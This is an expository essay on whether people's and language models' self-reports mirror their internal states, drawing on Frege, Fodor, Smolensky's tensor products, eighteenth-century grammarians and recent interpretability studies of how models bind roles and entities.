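# Does the linguistic form of verbal reports mirror the structure of internal states?

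## What it would mean for a report to mirror a state

People describe their own minds when they say what they believe, what they were just thinking, or how they reached a decision. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce similar sentences about themselves. A report is the words that a speaker or model offers as a description of its own state or process, and an internal state is whatever in the mind or model the report is about. The question of whether the state has anything like the form of the words is old, and William of Ockham analysed the structure of a mental language in detail in about 1323. Researchers can now also study the question experimentally, because they can read and alter a language model's internal states.

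Suppose a woman multiplies 17 by 24 in her head and answers 408. She explains that she multiplied 17 by 20 to get 340, multiplied 17 by 4 to get 68, and added the results. A language model may give the same answer and explanation. The arithmetic is correct, but that does not show that the woman or the model reached 408 this way, since anyone who can multiply could have given the explanation without knowing how either of them did it.

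Her words might describe what went on in her, in which case they are accurate or inaccurate in the way a witness's statement is. They might instead express a state without describing it. If she says only "It's 408", she voices a belief, but she is talking about numbers, not herself. Camp's *Thinking with maps* (2007) notes that some philosophers analyse utterances in general as voicing inner thoughts, while others treat thought as a kind of inner speech. Or the words might be part of the calculation. If she had muttered "340" and "68" as she worked, the muttering might have held the intermediate results for her, and an interruption might have made her lose the answer. Many language models likewise write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes that text as a form of working memory.

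Timing distinguishes some of these cases. Words that come after the answer cannot have helped produce it, but words that come before it can both help produce it and describe how it is produced. They may help a good deal even if the description is poor.

### Content and vehicle

A declarative sentence states a proposition, which is what the sentence says and can be true or false. If John wrongly believes that Paris is north of London, he stands in a certain relation to that proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* says that philosophers agree on little about propositions beyond this link to truth. Some identify a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true, while others take it to be a structure made up of objects and properties. The choice matters when asking whether a sentence and a thought have matching parts, because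 a set of situations has no subject or predicate.

People can have different attitudes toward the same proposition. One person believes that Elvis is dead, another fears it, and a third regrets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* describes a view on which these attitudes are different relations to the same representation.

A state's content is what it represents, and its vehicle is the physical or computational thing that does the representing. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan characterises a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. The sentence "Paris is north of London" has the same content whether it is written in pencil or in Braille, but the vehicles are different.

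The content of a mental state does not settle how the state itself is structured. Jerry Fodor, who revived the idea of a mental language in the 1970s, said explicitly that a belief can have a complex proposition as its object without the state of believing being complex. The claim that the state is complex too needs its own argument.

Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, illustrates the difference with a sheet of paper that carries, among much else, the information that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy (both are suburbs of Melbourne). If the sheet is covered in writing, there may be a snippet with exactly that content. If it is a map, there is no such snippet, because any piece large enough to show that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy also shows that the two adjoin, and something of their size and shape. If it is a hologram of the map, breaking it up blurs the detail, but the pieces still show the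 general arrangement of the suburbs. For Lewis, the more a mental representation can be divided into pieces that each carry their own share of what the whole represents, the more it resembles language. If a mind is more like the map, he argues, "beliefs" is a bogus plural, like "mumps", which is plural in form but names a single condition.

A state can have a propositional content, something true or false that a sentence can state, while its vehicle is nothing like a sentence. Grzankowski holds this view about pictures. Camp, in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, grants that people can assess maps as true or false, and that a long enough sentence could capture the information in one. Her question is about format, meaning how users get information from a system of marks and what else changes when one mark changes. Moving the dot for one town changes its distance and direction from every other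 town, whereas altering one sentence in a list leaves the others unchanged.

Maps also have limits as vehicles of thought. No map is the negation of another map, and no map can express the thought that if the tenor is ill the concert is off. People readily form negative and conditional beliefs, so many cognitive scientists suppose that minds use several formats. Even then, a useful description of a mind or machine may not correspond to any vehicle inside it. In a 1977 review, Daniel Dennett gave the example of a rival designer who said of a chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark predicted the program's play well, but nothing in the program stood for that sentence. Fodor's side replied that a rule can be built into a system's operation without the system ever looking it up, and that nobody should expect to find such a rule represented there.

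### Mirroring

Mirroring is a match of structure, in which relations among the words correspond to relations within the state. The idea is easiest to see on paper. Let three towns, Alford, Brill and Cray, lie 6, 8 and 10 kilometres apart: Alford to Brill 6, Brill to Cray 8, Alford to Cray 10. On a map the three dots lie 3, 4 and 5 centimetres apart. Pair each dot with its town and call the pairing *f*. Then for any two dots *x* and *y*,

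ground distance from *f*(*x*) to *f*(*y*) = 200,000 × paper distance from *x* to *y*.

The pairing preserves structure because a relation among the dots corresponds to a relation among the towns. Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, argued that shared structure matters because it allows people to draw conclusions about a thing by reasoning about its representation. Someone with a ruler can measure on the map how far Cray is from Alford without going there.

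If a map marks towns with red dots, the redness corresponds to nothing about the towns. Similarly, some features of a report's wording may match the state while others belong only to the language, and the words alone don't show which are which. Mirroring also comes in degrees. An underground railway map, for example, preserves the order of the stations but not the distances between them. A claim that a report mirrors a state is therefore incomplete until it specifies which relation the report preserves.

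A standard objection to definitions of this kind is that a match is too easy to find. Given any three words and any three items in a brain, one can define a relation among the items that matches the order of the words. The remedy is to specify the relation beforehand and require that it affect what the system does. The most direct check is intervention, which means changing an internal state and observing whether the output changes as an explanation predicts.

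Most philosophical work on structural representation concerns the relation between mind and world, rather than between report and state. Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, gives the example of the primary visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons represent neighbouring areas of the visual field. Artiga (2024) observes in *Understanding Structural Representations* that the comparison with maps is a main motive for such accounts. But a state can mirror the world without the report mirroring the state. A woman whose knowledge of Melbourne is map-like can truly say, "I believe that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy". Her report has the content right, but the sentence corresponds to no separate part of the vehicle.

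### Order, parts and process

A report may mirror a state in three respects: order, parts and process. Order is sequence in time. Parts are the constituents of the state and their arrangement. Process is the series of causal steps that led to the outcome.

A report can mirror a state in any one of these ways without the others. "It felt hard, then it felt easy, and then I had it" may give the exact order of events, but it mentions no constituent of any thought and no cause of the answer. "I remembered it from school" may name the true cause of the answer 408 without describing the order of events or the make-up of the memory. And a person may say correctly that her belief concerns Ann, Ben and teaching, in a certain arrangement, without knowing where the belief came from, and with no order of events to report because all of it is present to her at once.

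Process and order do constrain each other, since causes come before their effects. If the woman really added 340 and 68, she had both products before she had the sum, but she need not have had 340 before 68. Speech has to mention one of them first, so a listener who takes "and then" literally can infer a sequence that never occurred, even when the speaker is right about every cause.

"Ann taught Ben" and "Ben taught Ann" contain the same three words but state different propositions because the words are arranged differently. A mind in which representations of Ann, Ben and teaching were merely active together would not yet have either thought. It would also need binding, which is whatever fixes which item fills which role. English marks the roles here by word order, though the passive "Ben was taught by Ann" reverses the names and keeps the roles. Since word order in "Ann taught Ben" marks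 roles, it gives no evidence that the speaker thought of Ann first.

### How a language model computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, the model holds a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in one version of Meta's Llama 2), and updates it layer by layer. The vector at one layer and one position is an activation. An internal state is a pattern of activations.

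*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how the vector changes from layer to layer. At the first layer, it encodes little more than which token is at that position. The intermediate layers add information that the model has computed. At the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine which token is likely to come next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to the text and begins another pass.

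Within a layer, some operations work on a single position. Others, called attention, bring in information from other positions, which are always earlier ones in models that write text from left to right. When such a model processes "Ann taught Ben", the vector at "Ben" can hold information about Ann and about teaching, but the vector at "Ann" can't hold any about Ben because he hasn't been mentioned yet.

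Computation therefore runs in two directions, upward through the layers at one position and rightward along the text. It does not run back down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, build on this point: in a standard model of this type, a result from a late layer can reach the early layers only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom of the next pass. They measured how much step-by-step computation fits between one token and the next by counting the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the upper bound is

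11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*,

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. The logarithm comes from attention, which has to sum over all positions. A machine can add *T* numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in about log₂ *T* rounds. At the model's maximum text length the bound is 11,662, so a very long text lengthens the chain by only about 3 per cent, although it hugely increases the work that goes on side by side. Writing is what lengthens the chain. As *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) puts the arithmetic, *T* tokens of output mean *T* forward passes in sequence.

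A claim about order in a model can thus concern the order of layers or the order of tokens, and the two can differ. The model that answered 408 and then explained itself produced the answer in a pass or two and the explanation in dozens of later ones. Those later passes could draw on the text, including the 408 already in it, and on activations at earlier positions, which attention makes available to higher layers at later positions. The architecture therefore permits a report that depends on the state it describes, as well as one put together from the visible text.

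Binding shows that the parts of a state can be hard to find even when every activation is open to inspection. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' activations for 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with their activations for a passive that keeps the roles ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and an active that swaps them ("the author saved the lawyer"). Human raters' judgments of similarity reflected who did what to whom, but the overall similarity of the models' activations followed the grammar, whether the roles were the same or reversed. Some attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, still captured the roles reliably in every construction. The models were small (8 billion parameters at most) and trained only to predict words, so the result may not carry over to current systems.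 It does show that a researcher who compared whole activations could take "Ann taught Ben" and "Ben taught Ann" for nearly the same state, even though a few components differed between them.

A model can also retrieve what it has bound in more than one way. Suppose a text states that Ann taught Ben and Carol taught Dan, and the model is then asked whom Carol taught. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes a positional mechanism, which goes to the second pair because it is second, a lexical mechanism, which goes to the pair that contains Carol, and a reflexive mechanism, which uses a pointer from Dan back to Dan himself. All three yield "Dan", so the report "Carol taught Dan" would match the arrangement of the parts under any of them but would not show which mechanism produced it.

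### Five views

Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have defended at least five views of how reports relate to internal states. On the language-of-thought view, thinking takes place in inner sentences, so a spoken sentence can match a thought part for part. On a second view, the whole thought is present at once, and speech spreads it out into a sequence that the thought never had. Others compare the sentence to a number on a thermometer, which measures a state correctly without copying its structure. On the interpretive view, people and models construct their reports afterwards from whatever evidence and general knowledge they have, much as an onlooker would. On the last view, the thought is not always complete before it is put into words, and the words are part of the thinking.

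## The view that thought is built like a sentence

People can understand sentences they have never heard before, even when the thought expressed is entirely new to them. In his late essay "Compound Thoughts" (1923), Gottlob Frege, the German logician who founded modern formal logic, argued that this would be impossible unless the thought had parts corresponding to the parts of the sentence, so that the structure of the sentence can serve as an image of the structure of the thought. Frege's word for "image" was *Bild*. The translation in NPTEL's *Module 3*, a set of Indian lecture notes on Frege, uses "model", and the one quoted in Lindeman's *The Logical Form of Psychological Reports* uses "mirror".

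Frege used "thought" to mean what a declarative sentence expresses, which is roughly what later philosophers call a proposition, rather than a mental event. Thoughts in this sense are timeless, and two people can have the same one. His claim therefore relates words to content, and it leaves open what the mental states that carry that content are like.

Frege also admitted that one thought can be divided in several ways. *The Decomposition of Thought* (Bice 2023) collects the passages. For Frege, "John loves Mary" and "Mary is loved by John" express the same thought, and the difference in emphasis does not matter to logic. "If John loves Mary, then John is happy" can be divided into two smaller thoughts joined by "if", or into John and what remains when his name is removed, "if loves Mary, then is happy". Frege said the same about ordinary objects. A regiment can be divided into battalions,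 companies or soldiers, and nothing about the regiment makes one of these divisions the right one. Double negation is a harder case. *The Composition of Fregean Thoughts* points out that Frege gave "not (not B)" the same sense as "B", although the first has two more negations than the second.

Michael Dummett, the best-known interpreter of Frege, thought these remarks could not all be about the same relation. He held that a thought must fundamentally be like a molecule, which has one set of atoms, rather than a country, which can be divided into regions in many ways. Bice replies that Frege never drew this distinction, and that even something built from parts need not have a unique set of them, since a chair can be assembled from pieces of wood or, in principle, from atoms. He compares a thought to a line, which can be cut at any point but still has a shape.

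If Bice is right, a thought can be divided in several ways, and a sentence matches one of them. Frege himself called talk of parts and wholes figurative when applied to thoughts. He added that thoughts have no origin, so "building up" a thought cannot be a process in time.

### Fodor's language of thought

Jerry Fodor located the structure in the mental representation that carries a thought's content, rather than in the content itself. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that the only plausible psychological models of perception, choice and learning treat them as computations, and that computation needs representations to work on. These representations could not be in English, because infants and animals also perceive and choose. A child learning a first language also needs some medium in which to frame guesses about what the words mean. Philosophers call this inner medium Mentalese.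 On Fodor's account, a woman who believes that Ann taught Ben has in her head a Mentalese sentence with symbols for Ann, Ben and teaching, and that sentence plays the role of a belief in her reasoning and action.

This argument supports inner representations, but these could be maps rather than sentences. The case for inner sentences rests more on two further arguments in Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (1988). The paper criticises connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with networks of simple connected units. Today's language models developed from such networks.

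The argument from productivity starts from the number of thoughts a person could have.

1. Apart from limits of memory, attention and lifespan, a person can think indefinitely many different thoughts.
2. A brain is finite, so it cannot store each of them separately.
3. A finite stock of symbols, with rules that can be applied again to their own results, yields indefinitely many combinations.
4. No other explanation does as well.
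5. So thoughts are combinations of symbols.

The first premise is the weak point because nobody ever has more than a finite number of thoughts, and a critic can refuse to set aside the limits of memory. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore rely more on systematicity, which does not require setting those limits aside.

1. Anyone who can think that Ann taught Ben can also think that Ben taught Ann.
2. This is no coincidence. It holds for people generally and across a wide range of thoughts.
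3. If both thoughts consist of the same symbols in different arrangements, whoever can build one has all that is needed to build the other.
4. If the thoughts had no parts, the ability to have one would guarantee nothing about the other.
5. So thoughts have parts, and the same parts recur in different arrangements.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared a mind without such parts to a tourist with a phrase book, who can memorise the phrase for "Ann taught Ben" without knowing how to say "Ben taught Ann". They claimed that thinkers, like native speakers, are never in that position.

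Systematicity is evidence that thought has recurring parts, but it doesn't show that those parts are arranged as they are in a sentence. Camp points out in *Thinking with maps* that maps are systematic too, since anyone who can draw Collingwood east of Fitzroy can also draw Fitzroy east of Collingwood.

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum tried to supply this in "The Best Game in Town" (2023). They listed six marks of a language-like format:

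- It has discrete constituents, so that one part can change or drop out while the others stay as they are.
- Its roles and fillers are independent. The symbol for Ann is the same whether she teaches or learns.
- It has predicate–argument structure, which means that it ascribes something to something.
- It has logical operators such as "not", "or" and "if".
- Its representations can enter into many kinds of inference, including automatic ones.
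- Its contents are abstract. It can represent a dog without representing any particular size or colour of dog.

They treat the marks as a cluster, so a format can be more or less like a language. They also looked for the marks where silent English is unlikely, including in vision, infants and animals. In one kind of experiment, a picture or word appears in a box on a screen, the box moves, and a second item appears in it. People respond faster if the second item matches the first in meaning, even if one is a word and the other a picture. The visual system seems to attach an abstract description to the box and keep it attached as the box moves. This is good evidence for abstract content tied to an object, but less direct evidence for sentences, because labeling an object doesn't require logical terms such as "if" and "not".

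These arguments all concern the parts of a thought, not their order. A computer program can store a sentence as a tree whose links record which word is the subject, with the whole tree in memory at once and the words in any physical location. Mentalese could work the same way. Medieval philosophers already worried about how a mental sentence could keep its structure if all its parts were present together, but Fodor needs only that the parts stand in the right relations, whatever order the speaker says them in. The language-of-thought view therefore predicts that the parts of "Ann taught Ben" match parts of the state it reports, but not that the speaker thought of Ann before Ben.

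### Tensor products: a structured state held all at once

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionists faced a dilemma, because a network with recurring, rearrangeable parts merely implements a language of thought in different hardware, and a network without them cannot explain systematicity. In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, a scheme that he thought escaped the dilemma.

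Sentence-like structure solves the problem of representing who did what to whom. Suppose a network represents Ann by the vector (1, 0) and Ben by (0, 1), and represents a sentence by adding the vectors for the people in it. We can leave out the verb because it would add the same amount to each sentence. Because addition ignores order, "Ann taught Ben" and "Ben taught Ann" both give (1, 1), and the sum doesn't show who taught whom.

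To fix this, Smolensky gives each role a vector too, say agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1), and multiplies each name's vector by its role's vector before adding. This multiplication is the tensor product, written ⊗, which turns two vectors into a grid of numbers called a matrix. The number in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th number of the name times the *j*th number of the role. In the table, a semicolon separates a matrix's top row from its bottom row.

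| Step | Ann taught Ben | Ben taught Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Add the names alone | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Multiply the teacher's name by agent | Ann ⊗ agent = [1 0; 0 0] | Ben ⊗ agent = [0 0; 1 0] |
| Multiply the learner's name by patient | Ben ⊗ patient = [0 0; 0 1] | Ann ⊗ patient = [0 1; 0 0] |
| Add the two products | [1 0; 0 1] | [0 1; 1 0] |
| Multiply the sum by agent | (1, 0), which is Ann | (0, 1), which is Ben |

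The two sentences now have different matrices. Multiplying either matrix by the agent vector recovers the teacher, and multiplying it by the patient vector recovers the learner. One state therefore holds a structured proposition at once, with its elements in no order.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the general form. For fillers *f* and roles *r*, the state is

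*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + … + *f*ₙ ⊗ *r*ₙ.

A network recovers the filler of role *j* by multiplying the state by a vector *u*ⱼ whose product with *r*ⱼ is 1 and whose product with every other role vector is 0. This leaves only *f*ⱼ. Such a vector exists for each role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

The scheme requires large matrices. If every name takes 64 numbers and there are 64 independent roles, the matrix has 4,096 cells, which is how many numbers an activation has in one version of Llama 2. Sentences inside sentences need still more. A network of fixed size can therefore hold only a limited amount of structure exactly, which fits human limits on memory better than it fits the unlimited capacity in the productivity argument.

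### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. In a classical system, a complex symbol never occurs without its constituents, so the constituents can be causes. For example, the written sentence "Ann taught Ben" contains the word "Ann", and a machine that reads the sentence can find that word and act on it. A network that uses tensor products holds only the sum of those products. The individual products are part of the mathematical description of the network but need not occur in it, so Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that they cannot cause anything.

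In the worked example, each product has a cell to itself, which hides the force of this objection. Suppose that Ann and agent are both (1, 1), and Ben and patient are both (1, −1). Then Ann ⊗ agent is [1 1; 1 1], Ben ⊗ patient is [1 −1; −1 1], and the sum is [2 0; 0 2]. Every cell of both products is nonzero, but two cells of the sum are zero. No cell or group of cells in the sum is "Ann as agent". The same matrix is also the sum of [2 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 2], which are different parts. Like Frege's thoughts, it can be divided in several ways, and the numbers alone give no reason to prefer one division.

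Multiplying this matrix by (½, ½) still gives (1, 1), which is Ann. Smolensky's answer, developed in papers of 1991 and 1995, builds on facts of this kind. He accepted that the only causes in a network are the activities of its units and the strengths of their connections. But the constituents still explain what the network does. If its connections are suited to the roles, one can prove that it will treat Ann as the teacher, and the proof refers to "Ann as agent". One could predict the same output from a list of unit activities, but the list wouldn't show why the network handles Carol and Dan the same way.

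In a sense, the parts also have separate effects. When a unit computes a weighted sum of the matrix's cells, its response is the sum of the responses it would give to each product separately. Similarly, two notes played together produce a single pattern of air pressure, but a filter can still pick out either one, and most people would say that both notes are in the sound. Fodor would answer that a language of thought needs more, since a mental process has to respond to the symbol itself. Whether that requirement is reasonable depends on what it means for a part to be present. If a part is present when changing it alone changes behaviour as expected from its role, then intervening on a network can settle whether it has parts.

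Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that even if some networks use tensor products, networks don't have to. A designer could equally build one that represents "Ann taught Ben" but not "Ben taught Ann". Systematicity would then be an accident of design, but they took it to be a law. In 1990, researchers had to build tensor products in by hand, whereas now they can look for them in networks that nobody designed to have them.

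### Evidence for constituents in language models

In an early result from 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave language models short texts stating, for example, that one person lives in France and another in Thailand. The activation at each name behaved roughly like the sum of a vector for the person and a second vector that served as a tag, and the activation at the matching country carried a corresponding tag. When the researchers swapped the tags, the models swapped their answers about who lived where. The tag can be added rather than multiplied because a model keeps a separate activation for every token, so the first person and France each have their own vector and need only matching tags.

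In 2024, Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt used these tags to build propositional probes, which extract statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. In some cases the probes correctly recovered the information in the text, but the model's own answer didn't match the binding it held internally, for instance because the answer followed a gender stereotype.

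*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which Smolensky co-wrote, describes the most direct search for tensor products. The researchers first chose a set of roles, such as subject, verb and object. They then fitted vectors for the words and roles so that the tensor product formula, followed by a fixed linear transformation, came as close as possible to the network's own activations. Finally, they replaced the real activation with the formula's output and let the network carry on. They report that behaviour changed little or not at all, both in small networks that copy or reverse lists and in large language models. They found tensor product structure in seven language models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b, and studied one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, closely on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

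A good fit could be just a convenient description of the network, so the researchers' interventions are stronger evidence. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they edited the activation so that "clever" modified the object instead of the subject, and left the text alone. The network then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is close to what Fodor and McLaughlin said could not happen, because changing one constituent had the effect that its role predicts. Fodor and McLaughlin could still reply that the edit changed a whole vector of numbers, and that the constituent is a separate part only in the researchers' description.

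McCoy and colleagues also fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" never appeared as the subject, and the formula still worked for sentences in which it did. A network could in principle have a separate, unrelated vector for each pairing of word and role, one for "scientist" as subject and another for "scientist" as object. The vector for "scientist" as subject would then be unpredictable from the other pairings, so the formula's success on it is evidence for real constituents that recur.

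Using a similar method, Zhang and McCoy trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of six items, then replaced the networks' internal states with the formula's output. The networks produced the right answer 99.97 per cent of the time on average. For English, they used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation in the activations of models built to produce a single vector per sentence, and for over 60 per cent in ordinary language models, measured at the full stop. This leaves much of the variation in ordinary language models unexplained, although those models also use the vector at the full stop for purposes other than summarising the sentence. The researchers also supplied the roles themselves and kept the sentence pattern fixed. If the word vectors are long enough, the same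 formula can assign an unrelated vector to every pairing, so a close fit alone cannot rule out the phrase book of pairs.

These findings partly answer the complaint that nothing makes a network systematic, because several kinds of network learned a similar solution through ordinary training, without having it built in. They do not show that the architecture guarantees systematicity, as Fodor and McLaughlin wanted. The regularity may come from the training material, which was itself systematic, whether it was human text or lists in which any item could occur in any place.

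### Roles that are hard to find

*A Bag of Concepts* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe trained to tell agent from patient with some words also works with others, as it might be expected to if a model keeps roles and fillers independent. The tests used Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, with 2,400 sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. The grammar and the order of mention varied so that neither indicated the role. When the training and test sentences used the same pair of people, a linear probe on the full activation at the end of the sentence identified the role 97.5 to 98.9 per cent of the time. A readout of the same activations as a list of words lost nearly all of the information about roles. When the probe was trained on two pairs and tested on the third, its accuracy fell to 28 per cent at the end of the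 sentence, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance, and was 59 to 64 per cent at the token for the person in question.

This looks like evidence for the phrase book, but a tensor product would also make the probe fail. In the worked example, the difference between "Ann taught Ben" and "Ben taught Ann" is

[1 −1; −1 1] = (Ann − Ben) ⊗ (agent − patient).

A probe that learns this difference has learned something about Ann and Ben as well as about roles. It should not be expected to work for Carol and Dan, whose difference is (Carol − Dan) ⊗ (agent − patient). To read a role from a tensor product, one has to specify a person. The person's own token already does this, and the probe did transfer a little there. At the end of the sentence, the arithmetic predicts chance performance, which does not explain a score as low as 28 per cent. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to how they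 set up the test, and two pairs are very few to learn a general role from.

The earlier result from Denning and colleagues is harder to reconcile with tensor products. They found that the overall similarity of activations followed grammar more than roles, with little evidence of roles in any subset of the models' hidden units either. In the worked example, the matrices for "Ann taught Ben" and "Ben taught Ann" have no overlap, since multiplying them cell by cell and adding the results gives zero. If the models had used roles as distinct as these, and little else, the difference would have been easy to see. But if agent and patient point in nearly the same direction, swapping the names changes the state only slightly, and the effect of grammar can easily hide the change. So the models may well have constituents, but who did what to whom need not account for much of an activation.

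### Addresses and shortcuts

A model can also track who goes with what using something simpler than a grammatical role. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts several sentences long, such as one in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They numbered the people and the relations by order of introduction, so Berlin belongs to person 2 and relation 2. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both numbers could be read from just a few directions in the activation at the city's name. The cities formed a grid when plotted along two of these directions, with people along one axis and relations along the other.

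The researchers then moved the activation for "Berlin" around the grid and asked the model where Jose lives. The score for "Berlin" was highest in its own cell and fell as the activation moved away. When they shifted the person number or the relation number used to answer a question, the model's answer moved towards the one in the neighbouring cell. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions reduced accuracy sharply, while random directions had little effect.

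This grid has some features of a language-like format. The person and the relation vary independently, and changing either has a predictable effect. But the grid encodes something closer to "second person, second relation" than to "Jose" and "lives in". Like a row and column in a spreadsheet, it specifies a location, which may be enough for the model to retrieve the answer. The grid seems to be more than a count of words, because it kept its shape when Dai and colleagues shuffled the order of later mentions, and relations with similar meanings had similar positions. However, the texts were synthetic, and both models had only about 8 billion parameters.

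The strongest evidence for shortcuts comes from *Mixing Mechanisms*, which studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It describes three mechanisms for finding an answer, which use its position, the word in the question, or a direct pointer to the answer. These normally give the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of texts that would make them give different ones. One text read "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. The other listed Ann second, said she loves pie, and asked what she loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the model as it read the first. The model should then answer "jam" if it had stored "second in the list", "ale" if it had stored "Ann", and "pie" if it had stored a pointer to pie.

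With 20 people in the list, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, though many of the others fell close to the position it indicated, as if the information about position were only approximate. The researchers then predicted one small model's next-token probabilities and scored the match from 0 to 1. The prevailing account, based on position alone, scored 0.44. Treating all the answers as equally likely scored 0.50, and a mixture of the three mechanisms scored 0.95.

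A system that stored "Ann loves ale" as a Mentalese sentence would not need to track Ann's position in the list. The models rely on position where it works and on other cues where it doesn't, which favours the view that they use a collection of simple methods rather than a single store of structured propositions. They may still have constituents, because retrieving ale by way of Ann requires the two to be bound in some way. People also remember the beginning and end of a list best, so the models' trouble with the middle does not set them apart. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have attributed that trouble to memory and still held that thought uses inner sentences. The interventions are harder for them to explain that way, because an answer like "jam" fits only the position carried over from the other text, and neither Ann nor the pointer to pie leads to it.

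## The view that a thought is present at once and speech spreads it out

The language-of-thought view is about the parts of a thought and leaves open when each part occurs. A second view is that a woman who says "Ann taught Ben" has the whole thought at once, and that the order of the words comes from speaking. A speaker can make only one sound at a time, so any spoken report has to be a sequence.

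### Speech as the division of a whole

In the eighteenth century, French grammarians debated which language follows the natural order of ideas. Latin lets a writer put the object before the verb or separate an adjective from its noun, and French mostly doesn't. According to *Diderot thought through images*, Denis Diderot only pretended to ask the same question in his *Letter on the Deaf and Dumb* (1751). He thought the ideas in a single state of mind have no order for a language to follow. He wrote that if the mind could command twenty mouths, each could say its own word and all the ideas would come out together. He also compared the mind to a moving picture that speakers are always trying to paint. Painting it takes time, although the picture exists all at once. Because the picture moves, one state of mind still follows another, and Diderot denied only that there is a sequence within each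 state.

His contemporary Étienne Bonnot de Condillac agreed, writing in his *Grammar* (1775) that a thought with no succession in the mind acquires one in speech, which breaks it into as many parts as it contains ideas. His *Logic* (1780) gives the example of a country house whose shutters open for a moment on a wide view and then close. The visitors have seen everything, but they could not describe it. To know the view, they would have to look at one thing after another and then put the things back together in their minds. So for Condillac, the parts of a thought become distinct to the thinker only when he goes through them one by one, as he does in speech.

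William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), went further and denied that a thought has such parts. He diagrammed the thought expressed by "the pack of cards is on the table", with time along the bottom and the contents of the mind above it. On his account, the whole thought is present before the speaker begins, as an intention to say the sentence. The cards are most prominent in her mind while she says "cards", and the table is later. But James held that the thought lasts as long as the sentence and that every moment of it, however short, is a thought of the whole fact. The thought is fullest at the end, when she has heard herself say the sentence.

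The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt based his theory of the sentence on a similar idea. In his 1900 volumes on language, he defined a sentence as the expression in words of how a whole idea is divided into logically related components. He called the sentence both simultaneous and successive because the whole stays in consciousness while attention moves from component to component. The linguist Hermann Paul gave the opposite account in *Principles of the History of Language*, first published in 1880. For Paul, a sentence is the sign that several ideas have come together in the speaker's mind, and the means of bringing them together in the hearer's. The speaker starts with one idea, which Paul called the psychological subject, and attaches another to it.

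These accounts make different predictions about "Ann taught Ben". If Wundt is right, the speaker knows before she says "Ann" that Ann did the teaching. If Paul is right, she could start with Ann because Ann came to mind, and work out the rest as she speaks.

The best-known image for Wundt's side of this dispute comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In *Thinking and Speech*, Vygotsky (1934) writes that when he wants to say that he saw a barefoot boy in a blue shirt running down the street, he has the boy, the shirt, its colour, the running and the lack of shoes together in one act of thought, which speech divides into words. He adds that an orator may take several minutes to develop a thought that was in his mind as a whole. He compares thought to a hovering cloud that releases a shower of words.

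Vygotsky's example of the boy is persuasive partly because it describes a visible scene, and we see a shirt and its colour together whether or not we think of them together. It is less obvious that someone who thinks the concert is off if the tenor is ill has the illness and the cancellation in mind at once. Vygotsky also gave the example of a person who is asked why a clock has stopped. She might answer "The clock fell" or "I was just dusting here", and either answer could express the thought that it wasn't her fault. He also cited a character in a story by Gleb Uspensky who is tormented by a thought he cannot put into words, which Vygotsky said would be impossible if thought and speech had the same structure. These cases show that a thought can differ from its wording, but not that the thought was complete before it was put into words. Vygotsky himself held that words complete a thought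 rather than express it, and he said that the character's thinking had begun but not succeeded.

### The medieval problem

If a thought is present all at once, the order of its parts cannot show how they fit together. Two medieval theologians, Gregory of Rimini in the 1340s and Peter of Ailly in about 1372, drew a radical conclusion from this difficulty. Spade reconstructs their arguments in *Gregory of Rimini and Peter of Ailly*. The arguments concern the mental sentences that Ockham took to be the same for all people and to underlie every language, not silent speech in Latin or French, which plainly runs word by word.

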